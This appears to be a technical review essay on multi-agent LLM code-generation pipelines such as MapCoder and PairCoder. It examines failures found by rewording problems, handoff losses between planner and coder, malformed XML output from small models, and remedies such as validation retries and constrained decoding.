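Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost at each handoff between agents. However, the coding prompts in PairCoder, MapCoder and CodeSIM include the full problem description alongside the plan, so the coding agent can still use a detail missing from the plan, but only if it notices that detail in the description.

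### An agent between planner and coder

Lyu and colleagues propose a two-part repair. The pipeline first writes two more versions of the problem statement, using the same four operations as before, and divides its ten attempts among the three versions, so an unlucky wording affects only some of the attempts.

The second part is a monitor agent between the planning and coding agents. It adds explanations to the plan that cover key terms, phrases about quantity, steps that need splitting up, and three edge cases with how to handle them. In HumanEval task 18, for instance, MetaGPT's plan mentioned the empty-substring case but not how to handle it. The monitor supplied examples and the logic for that case, and the coding agent then wrote a correct program. After the coding agent finishes, the monitor reads the program without running it and returns it once for revision if it departs from the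 explained plan.

The repaired pipelines solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures the search had found. Both extremes come from small groups (8 of 20 for PairCoder and 8 of 9 for MetaGPT). Across all combinations, they solved 512 of 860 failures, or about 60%.

Lyu and colleagues treat the success rate before repair as zero because the pipeline had already failed ten times on each case. But the search selected those cases because they had failed. If a pipeline solves a problem one time in five however it is worded, ten more attempts without repair would include a success 89% of the time. A plain rerun of the failures would be needed to tell what share of the 60% would have recovered without the monitor.

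The breakdown by failure type for the self-collaboration pipeline with GPT-3.5 leaves the same doubt. The repair solved 83.9% of the planner-coder gap failures, which the monitor was designed to fix. It also solved 57.1% of the failures from wrong plan logic, although the monitor was meant to clarify the plan, not correct it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that explaining a plan can also correct it, but fresh attempts with different wordings would produce the same pattern.

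The study describes using half of each dataset to find failures and the other half for the repair, to avoid leakage, but the published counts don't fit that description. MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 loses 21 of all 165 CodeContests problems in the search, and the repair results for the same combination also cover 21 failures. The study therefore probably tested the monitor's prompt, which targets the five error patterns, on some of the failures used to design that prompt. The harm is likely small, because the prompt contains general instructions and no answers to particular problems.

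Running the search again on the repaired pipelines gives stronger evidence, because the original and repaired pipelines then face the same kind of search with the same number of attempts. The search found fewer failures in all three repaired pipelines. The largest reduction was 85.7%, for PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval, while reductions for the self-collaboration pipeline ranged from 28.6% to 53.8%.

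In the GPT-3.5 ablation, MetaGPT, which writes abstract plans, gained most from the explanations, while PairCoder, whose plans are clearer, gained more from the extra wordings. Removing the code check did the least harm. That fits with *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), which found that models are unreliable at judging whether code matches a description. Their accuracy fell by roughly 20 to 40 points when the prompt required an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict.

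The repair added 2.7 to 3.7 seconds per attempt on HumanEval, about a quarter more than the original running time.

### Whether splitting the work causes the fragility

Lyu and colleagues describe the planner-coder gap as a structural flaw of multi-agent systems. To support that, they would have to show that rewording a problem affects the same model less when it writes the program alone. They never tested the underlying models alone on the reworded problems, so their results can't show whether the weakness comes from the pipelines or the models inside them.

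Single models are sensitive to wording too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reviews a test in which equivalent paraphrases of a description changed the output of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in nearly half of the cases. In another test it reviews, NLPerturbator, performance fell by up to 21.2% under 18 kinds of natural variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that word-level changes to HumanEval prompts made scores collapse almost completely, because the models copied the altered words into their code and the programs no longer ran. This collapse is weak evidence of how well the models understood the prompts, but it too occurred with no handoff between agents.

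These figures can't settle the comparison. NLPerturbator's 21.2% comes from applying fixed kinds of change, while Lyu and colleagues kept rewording each problem until the pipeline failed, which should give larger drops for any system. On HumanEval their pipelines lost between 10.0% and 42.2%, a range that includes the single-model figure. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases all change the code that single models write, but it scored how similar the programs were, not whether they worked. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites drops in pass@1 of 20–40%, but for descriptions that are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, so the rewording changed the task.

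*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) comes closest to the missing control. It gives a single model increasingly distant paraphrases of a task and stops when the model's program first behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original task. Like Lyu and colleagues' search, this looks for a breaking point, but it tests whether the model's programs agree with each other, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as robust. A direct control would run Lyu and colleagues' search on each backbone alone, with the same rewrites and budget.

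Rewording can also help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* describes cases where a changed description of the input led the model to rewrite its parsing code, which removed a bug. A search that keeps only harmful rewrites misses such gains. They are presumably one reason Lyu and colleagues' extra wordings repaired some failures.

Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, found that a pipeline with separate planning and coding models solved fewer problems than either of its models did alone. A general model with 32 billion parameters wrote the plans, and a specialised model with 14 billion wrote the code. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, the pipeline solved 124 of 164 problems, while the coding model alone solved 128 and the planning model alone solved 138.

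Miller examined 15 problems that the coding model solved alone and failed with a plan. In seven, the plan suggested a library function and the coding model used it without importing it. In five, the plan was right and the coding model introduced a subtle bug while following it. In two, the plan added edge cases that didn't exist, and in one it corrected a deliberate misspelling in a variable name, so that the program no longer matched the required signature. At least 12 of the 15 therefore arose between an acceptable plan and the code. Because the coding model had solved these problems alone, this is better evidence of a cost of splitting than Lyu and colleagues' failure counts. Plans also rescued 14 other problems, though, so the net loss was small. (The difference of one matches the scores on the original HumanEval, where the pipeline solved 132 problems against 133, and not the loss of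 four on HumanEval+.)

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison with newer models, using 175 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 function-level tasks from Code2Bench. They allowed no debugging and switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes. Fourteen models wrote code both directly and from their own plans on both benchmarks. The plans raised the score in 11 of these 28 comparisons and lowered it in 17.

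Whether planning helped depended strongly on the model family. Every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model did worse with its own plans on both benchmarks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and nearly all the Qwen models did better. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost the most, falling from 65.14% to 56.57% on LiveCodeBench, or about 15 problems. One possible reason is that the planning prompt forbids deliberation, so the model has to commit to an algorithm before working through the problem.

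Wang and colleagues also gave the same plans to different coding models, which shows the effect of the coder more directly than sorting failures by hand. These are pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench, with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Coding model | Without a plan | With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86% | 26.10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57% | 50.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43% | 53.52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29% | 71.05% |
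| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14% | 72.95% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71% | 66.86% |

With identical plans, scores range from 26.10% to 72.95%, so a weak coding model fails on many plans that a stronger one turns into working programs. Some of the difference may come from strong models correcting poor plans. The three strongest coders and Qwen3.8-27B score within about six points of each other. The loss between plan and code therefore depends heavily on the coding model's ability, and it is probably smaller with current models than with the three backbones Lyu and colleagues tested.

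A good plan can also help when a different model writes the code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than either model did alone. That gain required a planner that wrote better plans than the coder did, but most pipelines, including MapCoder and CodeSIM, use the same model for both roles.

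## Malformed output between agents

After a format failure, the next agent gets no input at all, whereas a coding agent that misreads a plan still has one. MapCoder faces this risk before it writes any programs. The retrieval agent has to answer in XML, and so does the planning agent when it gives its confidence in a plan, so a problem with three exemplars requires four XML replies. The plans pass to the coding agent as plain text. The coding and debugging agents return programs, which the pipeline usually reads from a fenced code block.

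### How MapCoder reads a retrieval reply

For the fractions problem, a valid reply could look like this, with two exemplars and most of the tutorial left out:

```
<root>
<problem>
<description>Decide whether p/q has a finite decimal expansion.</description>
<code>
from math import gcd
p, q = map(int, input().split())
q //= gcd(p, q)
for f in (2, 5):
    while q % f == 0:
        q //= f
print("Finite" if q == 1 else "Infinite")
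</code>
<planning>1. Reduce the fraction. 2. Divide out every 2 and 5.
3. Check that 1 remains.</planning>
</problem>
<algorithm>Number theory. Reduce the fraction, then ...</algorithm>
</root>
```

MapCoder's code processes the reply in five steps:

1. Delete any code-fence marks, which models often put around XML.
2. Wrap the contents of every description, code, planning and algorithm tag in a CDATA section, which makes an XML parser treat everything inside it as plain text.
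3. Parse the result with Python's standard XML library. If that fails, try again with an extra pair of root tags around the reply, and then with only an extra opening root tag.
4. Look up the fields by name: the description and plan of each exemplar, and the algorithm block.
5. Paste these fields into the planning prompts.

Step 2 deals with a common problem in XML that contains code. A strict parser rejects a line such as `while i < n` because `<` opens a tag. Inside a CDATA section, the parser reads `<` as plain text, so its use in an exemplar's program doesn't break a reply whose tags are otherwise correct.

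The exemplar's program takes up much of the reply, but the planning prompt that Islam and colleagues published includes only the exemplar's description and plan. If the reply ends partway through a program, the run loses its input because of text that no later agent would have read.

Now take a malformed reply to the pair-counting problem:

```
<root>
(three complete problem blocks)
<algorithm>
Sliding Window
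<description>
Keep a window over the list and move its two ends forward.
</description>
</algorithm>
```

This shortened version has the same two formatting faults as the 7B reply that Lee and colleagues published: a description tag inside the algorithm block and an unclosed root tag.

The missing closing tag stops the run because none of the three parsing attempts can repair it. Adding a pair of root tags still leaves one tag open, and adding another opening tag leaves two.

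The description tag would also cause a parsing error, even with the root closed, because of the pipeline's own cleaning step. A description inside an algorithm block is legal XML, although the schema doesn't allow for it. But step 2 wraps the contents of both tags in CDATA sections, which can't nest, so the outer section ends where the inner one should. The parser has treated the opening description tag as plain text, so it raises an error when it reaches the unmatched closing tag.

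### Which faults stop a run

The same code tolerates some faults that look serious and fails on others that look trivial.

| Fault in the retrieval reply | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Less than" sign in the program | Harmless, because of the CDATA section |
| New tag, such as `<name>`, inside the algorithm block | Harmless, the parser reads it as text |
| No root tags, or only the opening one missing | A later parsing attempt repairs it |
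| Closing root tag missing | All three parsing attempts fail |
| `<plan>` written instead of `<planning>` | The XML can be valid, but the lookup finds no plan |
| A friendly remark after the closing root tag | The extra root tags make it valid, but every field is now one level too deep for the lookup |
| Only one exemplar | The XML is valid, but the loop over exemplars fails |

The last case comes from how the code converts XML into Python data. Several problem blocks become a list of records, but a single block becomes one record, so the loop runs over its field names instead of over exemplars. The run would therefore stop even if the model recalled one good example and formatted it correctly.

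The confidence replies are much shorter, but MapCoder scores all the plans before it codes any of them. An unreadable score for the third plan can therefore end the run before the coding agent has tried the first, even though the pipeline could work without the scores.

Formatting mistakes by the coding agent are harder to spot. If its reply has no fenced block, the pipeline runs the entire reply as a program, including any explanation, and gets a syntax error. If the reply has several blocks, the pipeline runs the last one, so a short usage example after the solution replaces the solution. The debugging agent receives both cases as ordinary failed tests. Only a block that opens and never closes leaves the pipeline with nothing to run. Counts of format failures therefore probably miss some of these mistakes.

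A generated program can also expect the wrong input format. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the input gives the numbers of lemons, apples and pears on three separate lines, but the 7B coding agent writes a program that expects all three on one line. Every message between the agents was readable in that run, so the error counts as a wrong answer, not a format failure.

Some replies contain no complete structure to repair. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) asked seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to extract information from about a hundred clinical notes as JSON, YAML or XML. The researchers could not extract any structured object from 221 replies, and in 218 of these the model repeated the same phrase or block without stopping.

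The malformed XML in that study had more varied faults. Models wrote tag names that began with a digit, used whole sentences as tag names, closed tags in the wrong order, left "&" and "<" unescaped, or stopped before the end.

The amount of information requested affected how many replies could be parsed more than model size did. When the prompt asked for everything medically relevant in a note, a standard parser could read between 39.3% and 61.7% of the XML replies, depending on the model. When it asked for one category, such as medications, the range was 81.6% to 98.4%. On the broad request, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did only slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter version (43.0% against 39.3%).

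MapCoder's retrieval prompt is closer to the broad request, since it calls for three problems, three programs, three plans and a tutorial in a single reply. But it specifies the tag names, which the clinical prompts left to the model.

### After a parse error

Lee and colleagues describe a pipeline that halts when the reply to its retrieval call is unreadable, but copies of the code handle this error differently. One modified copy repeats the call up to three times. If the reply is still unreadable, the copy continues with one blank exemplar and a blank tutorial, so the planning agent works from the problem statement alone and writes one plan instead of three. If a confidence reply contains no number after several attempts, this copy gives the plan a score of 100, which moves it to the front of the queue.

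These choices let the run continue, but they also hide the format failure, because a wrong program submitted afterward looks like any other wrong answer. Two teams running "MapCoder" with the same model could therefore report very different numbers of format failures.

### How often small models fail

Lee and colleagues counted format failures for the original, untuned MapCoder with two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They published the work for the second time at a conference in March 2026, but the models date from 2024.

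| Benchmark | Problems | Failures, Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCodeEval | 106 | 29 (27.4%) | 44 (41.5%) |
| APPS | 150 | 30 (20.0%) | 66 (44.0%) |
| CodeContests | 165 | 59 (35.8%) | 77 (46.7%) |
| HumanEval | 164 | 14 (8.5%) | – |
| MBPP | 397 | 68 (17.1%) | – |

With the general-purpose model, between a fifth and a third of contest runs ended this way. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the rate, since MBPP consists of basic tasks but had twice HumanEval's rate. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

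The ablation helps locate the failures. On xCodeEval, training only the retrieval agent cut the number of failures from 29 to 12, and training the planning agent as well cut it to zero. The runs used greedy decoding, so the trained retrieval agent should have written the same replies both times. The remaining 12 failures must then have come from the planning stage, presumably from the confidence replies.

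The original 29 failures can therefore be roughly split between retrieval and planning. With a reliable retrieval agent, the planning stage failed on 12 of 106 problems, or 11.3%. In the untuned pipeline, it could fail only on problems that got past retrieval. If r is the number of retrieval failures, then r + 0.113 × (106 − r) = 29, which gives r ≈ 19. So about 19 runs failed at retrieval and 10 at planning, assuming the planning agent breaks the schema equally often regardless of who wrote the exemplars.

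### How much accuracy the failures cost

After Lee and colleagues trained all four agents, pass rates rose and format failures disappeared from every benchmark except HumanEval, where one remained. The question here is how much of the gain in pass rates came from readable messages and how much from better content, such as a sounder plan or a more accurate program.

In the published xCodeEval counts, the untuned pipeline solved 14 of 106 problems (13.2%) and had format failures on 29. It therefore solved 18.2% of the other 77. If the 29 problems with format failures were like the rest, perfect formatting would have raised its overall score to about 18.2%. The tuned system scored 28.3%, so by this estimate formatting explains 5.0 of the 15.1 points between them, or about a third.

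| Benchmark | Untuned, all problems | Untuned, no format failure | Tuned | Share of the gain from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCodeEval | 14/106 = 13.2% | 14/77 = 18.2% | 28.3% | 33% |
| APPS | 9/150 = 6.0% | 9/120 = 7.5% | 8.0% | 75% |
| CodeContests | 10/165 = 6.1% | 10/106 = 9.4% | 13.3% | 46% |
| HumanEval | 116/164 = 70.7% | 116/150 = 77.3% | 82.9% | 54% |
| MBPP | 268/397 = 67.5% | 268/329 = 81.5% | 84.6% | 81% |

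(The tuned xCodeEval score of 28.30% is 30 problems out of 106. Lee and colleagues print 29 beside it in one table, but their ablation lists 24 solved without debugging and 6 with it, which makes 30.)

Most of the apparent improvement on MBPP comes from messages that the pipeline could read only after tuning, since the untuned model already solved 81.5% of the problems it was able to attempt. On xCodeEval, most of the gain must have another source. The APPS figure is nearly meaningless because the tuned system solved only three more problems than the untuned one.

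The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that each format failure leaves exactly one problem unsolved. That fits a pipeline that halts on a parse error. But if the pipeline sometimes recovered and solved the problem, some of the 14 solved problems on xCodeEval would have had format failures, and 18.2% would be too high.

The other assumption, that the lost problems are of average difficulty, is less certain. Harder problems tend to have longer statements and need longer programs, which gives the model more chances to break the schema. Neveditsin and colleagues found that longer notes produced unreadable replies more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.08). If the lost problems were harder than average, the estimate overstates the role of format. If the model would have solved them only half as often as the others, format's share would also halve, from 33% to 16% on xCodeEval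 and from 81% to 41% on MBPP. A list of the lost problems would settle the question, because one could check how the tuned system did on them.

On MBPP, the untuned pipeline had 68 format failures, and the tuned pipeline solved exactly 68 more problems. These are probably not the same 68 problems. The tuned pipeline still fails 15% of MBPP, so it presumably missed some of the 68 and made up the number by solving others that the untuned pipeline got wrong without a format failure.

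The ablation gives a partial check on xCodeEval. Training the retrieval agent removed 17 format failures. At an 18.2% pass rate, that should add about three solved problems, but the pipeline gained six. Training the planning agent removed the last 12 format failures, which should add two or three more, but the pipeline gained eight. Better content therefore probably contributed at both stages, and more at planning, which is consistent with the low format share for that benchmark.

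The same correction nearly closes the pipeline's gap with direct prompting on xCodeEval. Qwen2.5-7B solved 20 problems (18.9%) when Lee and colleagues asked it directly for a program, and 14 through the untuned pipeline. Without format failures, the four agents would have solved about 19 (18.2%), roughly the same as the single prompt. On CodeContests, the pipeline solved 10 problems and direct prompting solved 2, even though the pipeline lost more than a third of its runs.

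### Other backbone models

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is meant to be better at programming than the general-purpose model, but in the untuned pipeline it solved 9 xCodeEval problems against the general-purpose model's 14. At the general-purpose model's pass rate, its 15 extra format failures account for roughly three of those five problems. On CodeContests, it solved one problem fewer and had 18 more format failures, but it did slightly better among runs without a format failure (9 of 88, or 10.2%, against 9.4%).

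Lee and colleagues also replaced one agent at a time with the code-specialised model. The pipeline solved one to three fewer of the 106 problems after each replacement, and three fewer when the coding agent was replaced. They conclude that the coding role needs general reasoning as well as coding skill. The differences are too small to support that, but the format counts do show that training on code didn't make the model better at filling in an XML form.

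Llama3.1-8B had the most format failures, 94 on xCodeEval, and solved nothing, although direct prompting solved 7 problems. The zero is weak evidence that the model lacked ability, because only 12 runs produced output that could be parsed. If the model solved those at its direct rate of 6.6%, it would fail all 12 about 44% of the time. After agent-by-agent training, the same model had no format failures and solved 17 problems.

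Llama-3.1-8B can write XML when the task is small. In Neveditsin and colleagues' test, a standard parser could read 96.9% of its XML replies to requests for a single category. The model's near-total failure in MapCoder more likely comes from having to fit several programs, plans and a tutorial into one fixed set of nested tags, and then produce parseable confidence replies as well.

Qwen3-4B is newer than Qwen2.5-7B and better at solving contest problems alone, but it did much worse in a pipeline with only the retrieval, planning and coding agents. With direct prompting, it solved 24 xCodeEval problems (22.64%), or 28 with its built-in reasoning mode switched on. In the three-agent pipeline, it solved 4 (3.77%), while Qwen2.5-7B solved 12.

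Lee and colleagues attribute this to the same instability they saw with the earlier models, but they give no format-failure count for Qwen3-4B. If format failures caused the whole loss, and readable runs succeeded as often as direct prompts, four solved problems would imply about 18 readable runs and 88 format failures. This is possible, since Llama had 94, but wrong labels and poor plans could also explain part of the loss. After training, the three agents solved 32 problems, more than direct prompting did in either mode.

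CodeLlama-7B, an older code model, solved one xCodeEval problem in the untuned pipeline and three after training. Training helped it far more on HumanEval, where it went from 18 solved problems to 74.

When Islam and colleagues, who also created MapCoder, tested CodeSIM on four open models (Gemma2-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.1-70B), they left MapCoder out because they too found that open models often struggled to produce its output format. They compared CodeSIM with direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting (which has the model reason in steps before it answers) and Reflexion, which feeds test results back to the model.

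This is a sensible way to save computation, but the comparison therefore gives no figure for how often the format broke or how far CodeSIM is ahead of MapCoder on open models. A pipeline that halts on a third of its problems would have a low pass rate, and that rate would be useful to someone choosing a pipeline. The format problems weren't limited to the smallest models, since one of the four had 70 billion parameters.

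With CodeSIM, Llama3.1-8B scored 79.9% on HumanEval, compared with 42.1% for direct prompting. So a model that could hardly complete a MapCoder run could work in a pipeline with simpler messages. HumanEval is much easier than xCodeEval, though, which will explain some of the difference between the CodeSIM and MapCoder results.

### Error rates in 2026

Most models no longer have much trouble producing text that a parser can read. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a JSON schema, and checked whether each reply followed the schema and had the right values. The models ranged from 8-billion-parameter open models to commercial ones such as GPT-5.4. The main test had 5,000 text passages.

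Of the 21 models tested, six never produced invalid JSON, and 19 did so less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B did worst, with 659 unreadable replies out of 5,000, or 13.2%. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since the 8-billion-parameter Schematron-8B followed the schema 99.0% of the time.

Valid JSON can still break the schema, for example by leaving out a required field or nesting it in the wrong place, like MapCoder's `<plan>` tag. The median model met the full schema on text 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, and the worst models were Gemma-4-31B (94.5%), Ministral-3-14B (90.9%) and GPT-OSS 20B (85.8%).

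Wrong values were much more common than broken structure. On text, the best model filled in 83.0% of the fields correctly and the weakest 69.3%. In one example from a meeting transcript, the correct target age group for a product was 15 to 35 years, but a model returned "25 to 35" in a valid record. A format check in a coding pipeline would likewise miss a wrong algorithm label inside correct tags. The benchmark's strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", so some of these errors would be harmless in practice.

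Some models still follow schemas less reliably on long inputs. GPT-5.4's schema compliance fell from 99.9% on text passages to 86.9% on 115 meeting transcripts, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 85.8% to 53.9%, while Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B scored about 99% on both. These percentages give more weight to complex schemas on the text passages. A 2,048-token limit on replies may explain part of the drop.

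These rates don't carry over directly to MapCoder, because the benchmark's fields hold names, numbers and short phrases instead of whole programs, and Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. The rates do suggest that a current model would rarely omit a closing tag in a reply of moderate length, but this is a guess, because no one has published MapCoder's format-failure counts for these newer models.

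Separately, a reply that hits its token limit is cut off before its closing tags, however well the model follows the format. When Mikhailov and colleagues reran PairCoder with Gemma 4 in 2026, they limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. Replies were cut off on about 11% of the 165 CodeContests problems, or around 18, and they counted these problems as failures. They call the limit a material weakness of the resulting score, 70.5%.

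In the MARS pipeline, Gemma 4 returns complete C++ programs inside a JSON field, and a last step repairs mistakes in the standard parts of the program, such as input handling and headers. That step made a substantive change for only one problem, about 0.2% of all runs, so the model seems to have made few such mistakes.

PairCoder solved about 116 of the 165 problems. If all 18 truncated runs failed, it solved 79% of the other 147, which is a rough estimate of its score without truncation. Even if all 18 had succeeded, its score would have been at most about 81%. Truncation probably lowered the score by less than the 79% estimate implies, because a model tends to write its longest replies on the problems it finds hardest. But the loss could be as large as the 8.3 points by which PairCoder beat MARS, and it depends on a single setting unrelated to how the agents divide the work.

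## Preventing and repairing malformed output

To reduce format failures, a pipeline designer can ask for a simpler format, show the model a worked example, check each reply and retry if it is malformed, restrict the model's choice of tokens, or train the model to follow the schema. These remedies differ greatly in the resources they require. They all help the pipeline parse a reply, but most don't correct a wrong algorithm label or a bad plan inside it.

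### Simpler formats, and why code needs escaping

A fenced code block needs only an opening and a closing marker, and the program between them needs no changes. Code inside a JSON or XML field is harder to write because some characters in the program also have a meaning in the format, so the model has to escape them, replacing each with a substitute.

Suppose a program contains this line:

```
print("Finite\n", end="")
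```

A JSON string ends at the next plain double quote, so the model has to put a backslash before every quote in the program. The backslash is itself a special character, so the model has to double the one in `\n`:

```
"code": "print(\"Finite\\n\", end=\"\")"
```

If the model doesn't escape a quote, the JSON string ends too early and the parser reports an error. If it doesn't double a backslash, the mistake is harder to notice because the JSON stays valid. The parser turns `\n` into a real line break in the middle of the quoted text, and Python rejects the program. The pipeline then records a coding error, although the model's only mistake was in escaping the code for JSON.

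In XML, a model must escape "<" as `&lt;` and "&" as `&amp;`. MapCoder avoids this by wrapping fields in CDATA sections. But a CDATA section ends at the first `]]>`, and ordinary Python can contain that sequence, as in `if a[b[i]]>0:`. An exemplar with that line would break an otherwise correct reply.

*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested escaping directly by having models place a string full of special characters in one field of a large JSON schema. GPT-4o succeeded 37.14% of the time and Qwen-2.5 7B 11.11%. On schemas without such a string they scored 84.47% and 72.42%, so escaping caused most of the failures. The strings looked like random runs of symbols, which are probably harder to copy than familiar code. Both models date from 2024, and Gemma 4's few mistakes in MARS suggest that newer models do better.

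A reply in a simpler format usually carries less information, so the designer has to drop fields or make more calls. MapCoder could drop the exemplar's program, which its planning prompt never uses. But the retrieval agent writes each exemplar's plan after the code, which may improve the plan. No one has tested this. Even a fenced block doesn't guarantee well-formed output, since the coding agent still makes formatting mistakes.

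### Worked examples in the prompt

MapCoder's retrieval prompt gives the schema as a template, with instructions where the content should go. It does not include a completed reply, which would be easy to add. Li, Wan and Sui (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, used an untuned Llama-3-8B to break down logical arguments into labelled steps in JSON. Some replies had extra quotes, missing commas or unclosed braces, which crashed the scoring program. The researchers put every example answer in a fenced JSON block and added an instruction to output only valid JSON. The share of unparsable replies fell from 16% to 2%, and a short script corrected or flagged the rest.

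They made both changes at once, so it's unclear which mattered more. The earlier prompt probably contained the same examples without fences. If so, the drop shows the value of presenting examples in the exact output format, not of adding examples.

Longer prompts use more tokens and can also lower scores. When Li and colleagues varied the number of examples for one of their two steps, the score peaked at 0.75 with two examples and fell to 0.71 with four. A worked reply for MapCoder would have to include three problems with programs and plans, and a small model might copy the example's algorithm label along with its tags.

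Output could also be readable but wrong. On the first test set, the system scored only 0.08 out of 1 for the complete breakdown of the reasoning.

### Validation with retry

A validator parses each reply and checks that the required fields are there. If something is missing, the pipeline sends the model the error message and asks for a new version, up to a fixed number of attempts.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that checks XML replies against XSD schemas, which define the tags a document must contain. Brady prefers this to the common practice of fixing broken JSON with hand-written repair rules, because such rules accumulate and silently accept gradual changes in the format. Brady reports that models respond well to the validation error messages but gives no success rates, and the evidence comes from one installation over 23 days.

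Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, give measurements. Their pipeline writes formal models of an underwater vehicle, and a repair agent corrects any output that fails a check, up to a retry limit. They compared it with one direct call per stage, ten times for each backbone. For the stage that defines a modelling language, the results were:

| Backbone | Valid syntax, direct call | Valid syntax, with checks and repair | Match with expert's version, direct call | Match, with checks and repair |
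|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-max | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

In all ten direct calls, Qwen3-max left out the same mandatory declaration, a mistake that a one-line error message can explain. Agreement with the expert's version barely improved for Qwen3-max and got worse for the other two models. The repaired pipeline also had separate checking and restructuring agents, so the gain in valid syntax isn't due to retries alone.

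Retries also fail sometimes. At a later stage, the agents had to write a program that builds a model of the vehicle, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced a working one in ten runs, with or without the extra agents.

If each attempt independently breaks the schema with probability f, then n attempts all fail with probability fⁿ. By the estimate in the previous section, the untuned 7B model broke the schema in the retrieval call on about 19 of 106 xCodeEval problems, so f is about 0.18. Three attempts would all fail with probability 0.18³, or about 0.6%, which is less than one problem in 106.

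That estimate is optimistic for two reasons. Long, difficult problems probably cause repeated failures, so the attempts aren't independent. And with greedy decoding, a retry repeats the same output unless the pipeline adds the error message or switches to random sampling. If the token limit cut off the reply, the retry needs a higher limit.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, and the model can choose only among those. The rules come from a formal grammar. A grammar for a simplified version of MapCoder's confidence reply needs three lines:

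```
reply  -> "<confidence>" number "</confidence>"
number -> digit | digit digit | "100"
digit  -> "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

The vertical bar means "or". Suppose that the model has written the opening tag and that each digit is one token. Without the grammar, the model might start a sentence such as "I think" with probability 60%, write "8" with probability 30% and write "9" with probability 10%. The grammar allows only digits here, so the decoder sets the first probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, Z = 0.4. The model now picks "8" with probability 75% and "9" with probability 25%. After "8", it can write another digit or the closing tag, and after "85" it can write only the closing tag.

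In general, an allowed token gets the probability p/Z, where p is its original probability and Z is the total for all allowed tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to show when the method can't do harm. If the correct answer fits the grammar, its probability under the constraint is

P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

with one Z for each token. Every Z is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases. It offers no such protection if the grammar also restricts the reasoning, or if it rejects the correct answer.

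Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only when the model finishes its reply. A model can still repeat itself inside a free-text field until it reaches the token limit. In tests with six open models, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone running an open model can use it through software such as vLLM, but users of hosted models depend on what the provider offers. Only JSON was available for the Anthropic and xAI models in the same study, so MapCoder's XML schema would have to change for them.

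A carelessly written grammar can exclude valid code. The XML grammar in *The Format Tax* defines text as any characters except "<" and ">". That is reasonable for a short answer, but in a code field it would rule out `while i < n` and force the model to write a different program. A safer rule for code accepts everything up to the closing tag.

### Whether strict formats weaken reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict formats, particularly JSON mode, can hinder reasoning, although they help with classification. Looser formats generally did better on reasoning tasks. Unparsable replies were not the main cause of the weaker reasoning results, and a corrective prompt could fix many of them. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, disputed the findings the same year, arguing that the constrained and unconstrained conditions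 were not comparable.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They tested models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. On average, the six open models answered 61.5% correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for the format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

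Their scoring makes the unconstrained condition look better than it would in a pipeline, because they recovered answers from malformed replies that MapCoder's parser would have rejected. If valid and invalid replies were equally accurate, a strict parser would find a correct answer in about 32% of cases without constrained decoding (0.557 × 0.573) and 51% with it (0.922 × 0.557). So constrained decoding could slightly reduce reasoning accuracy and still greatly improve the pipeline's result.

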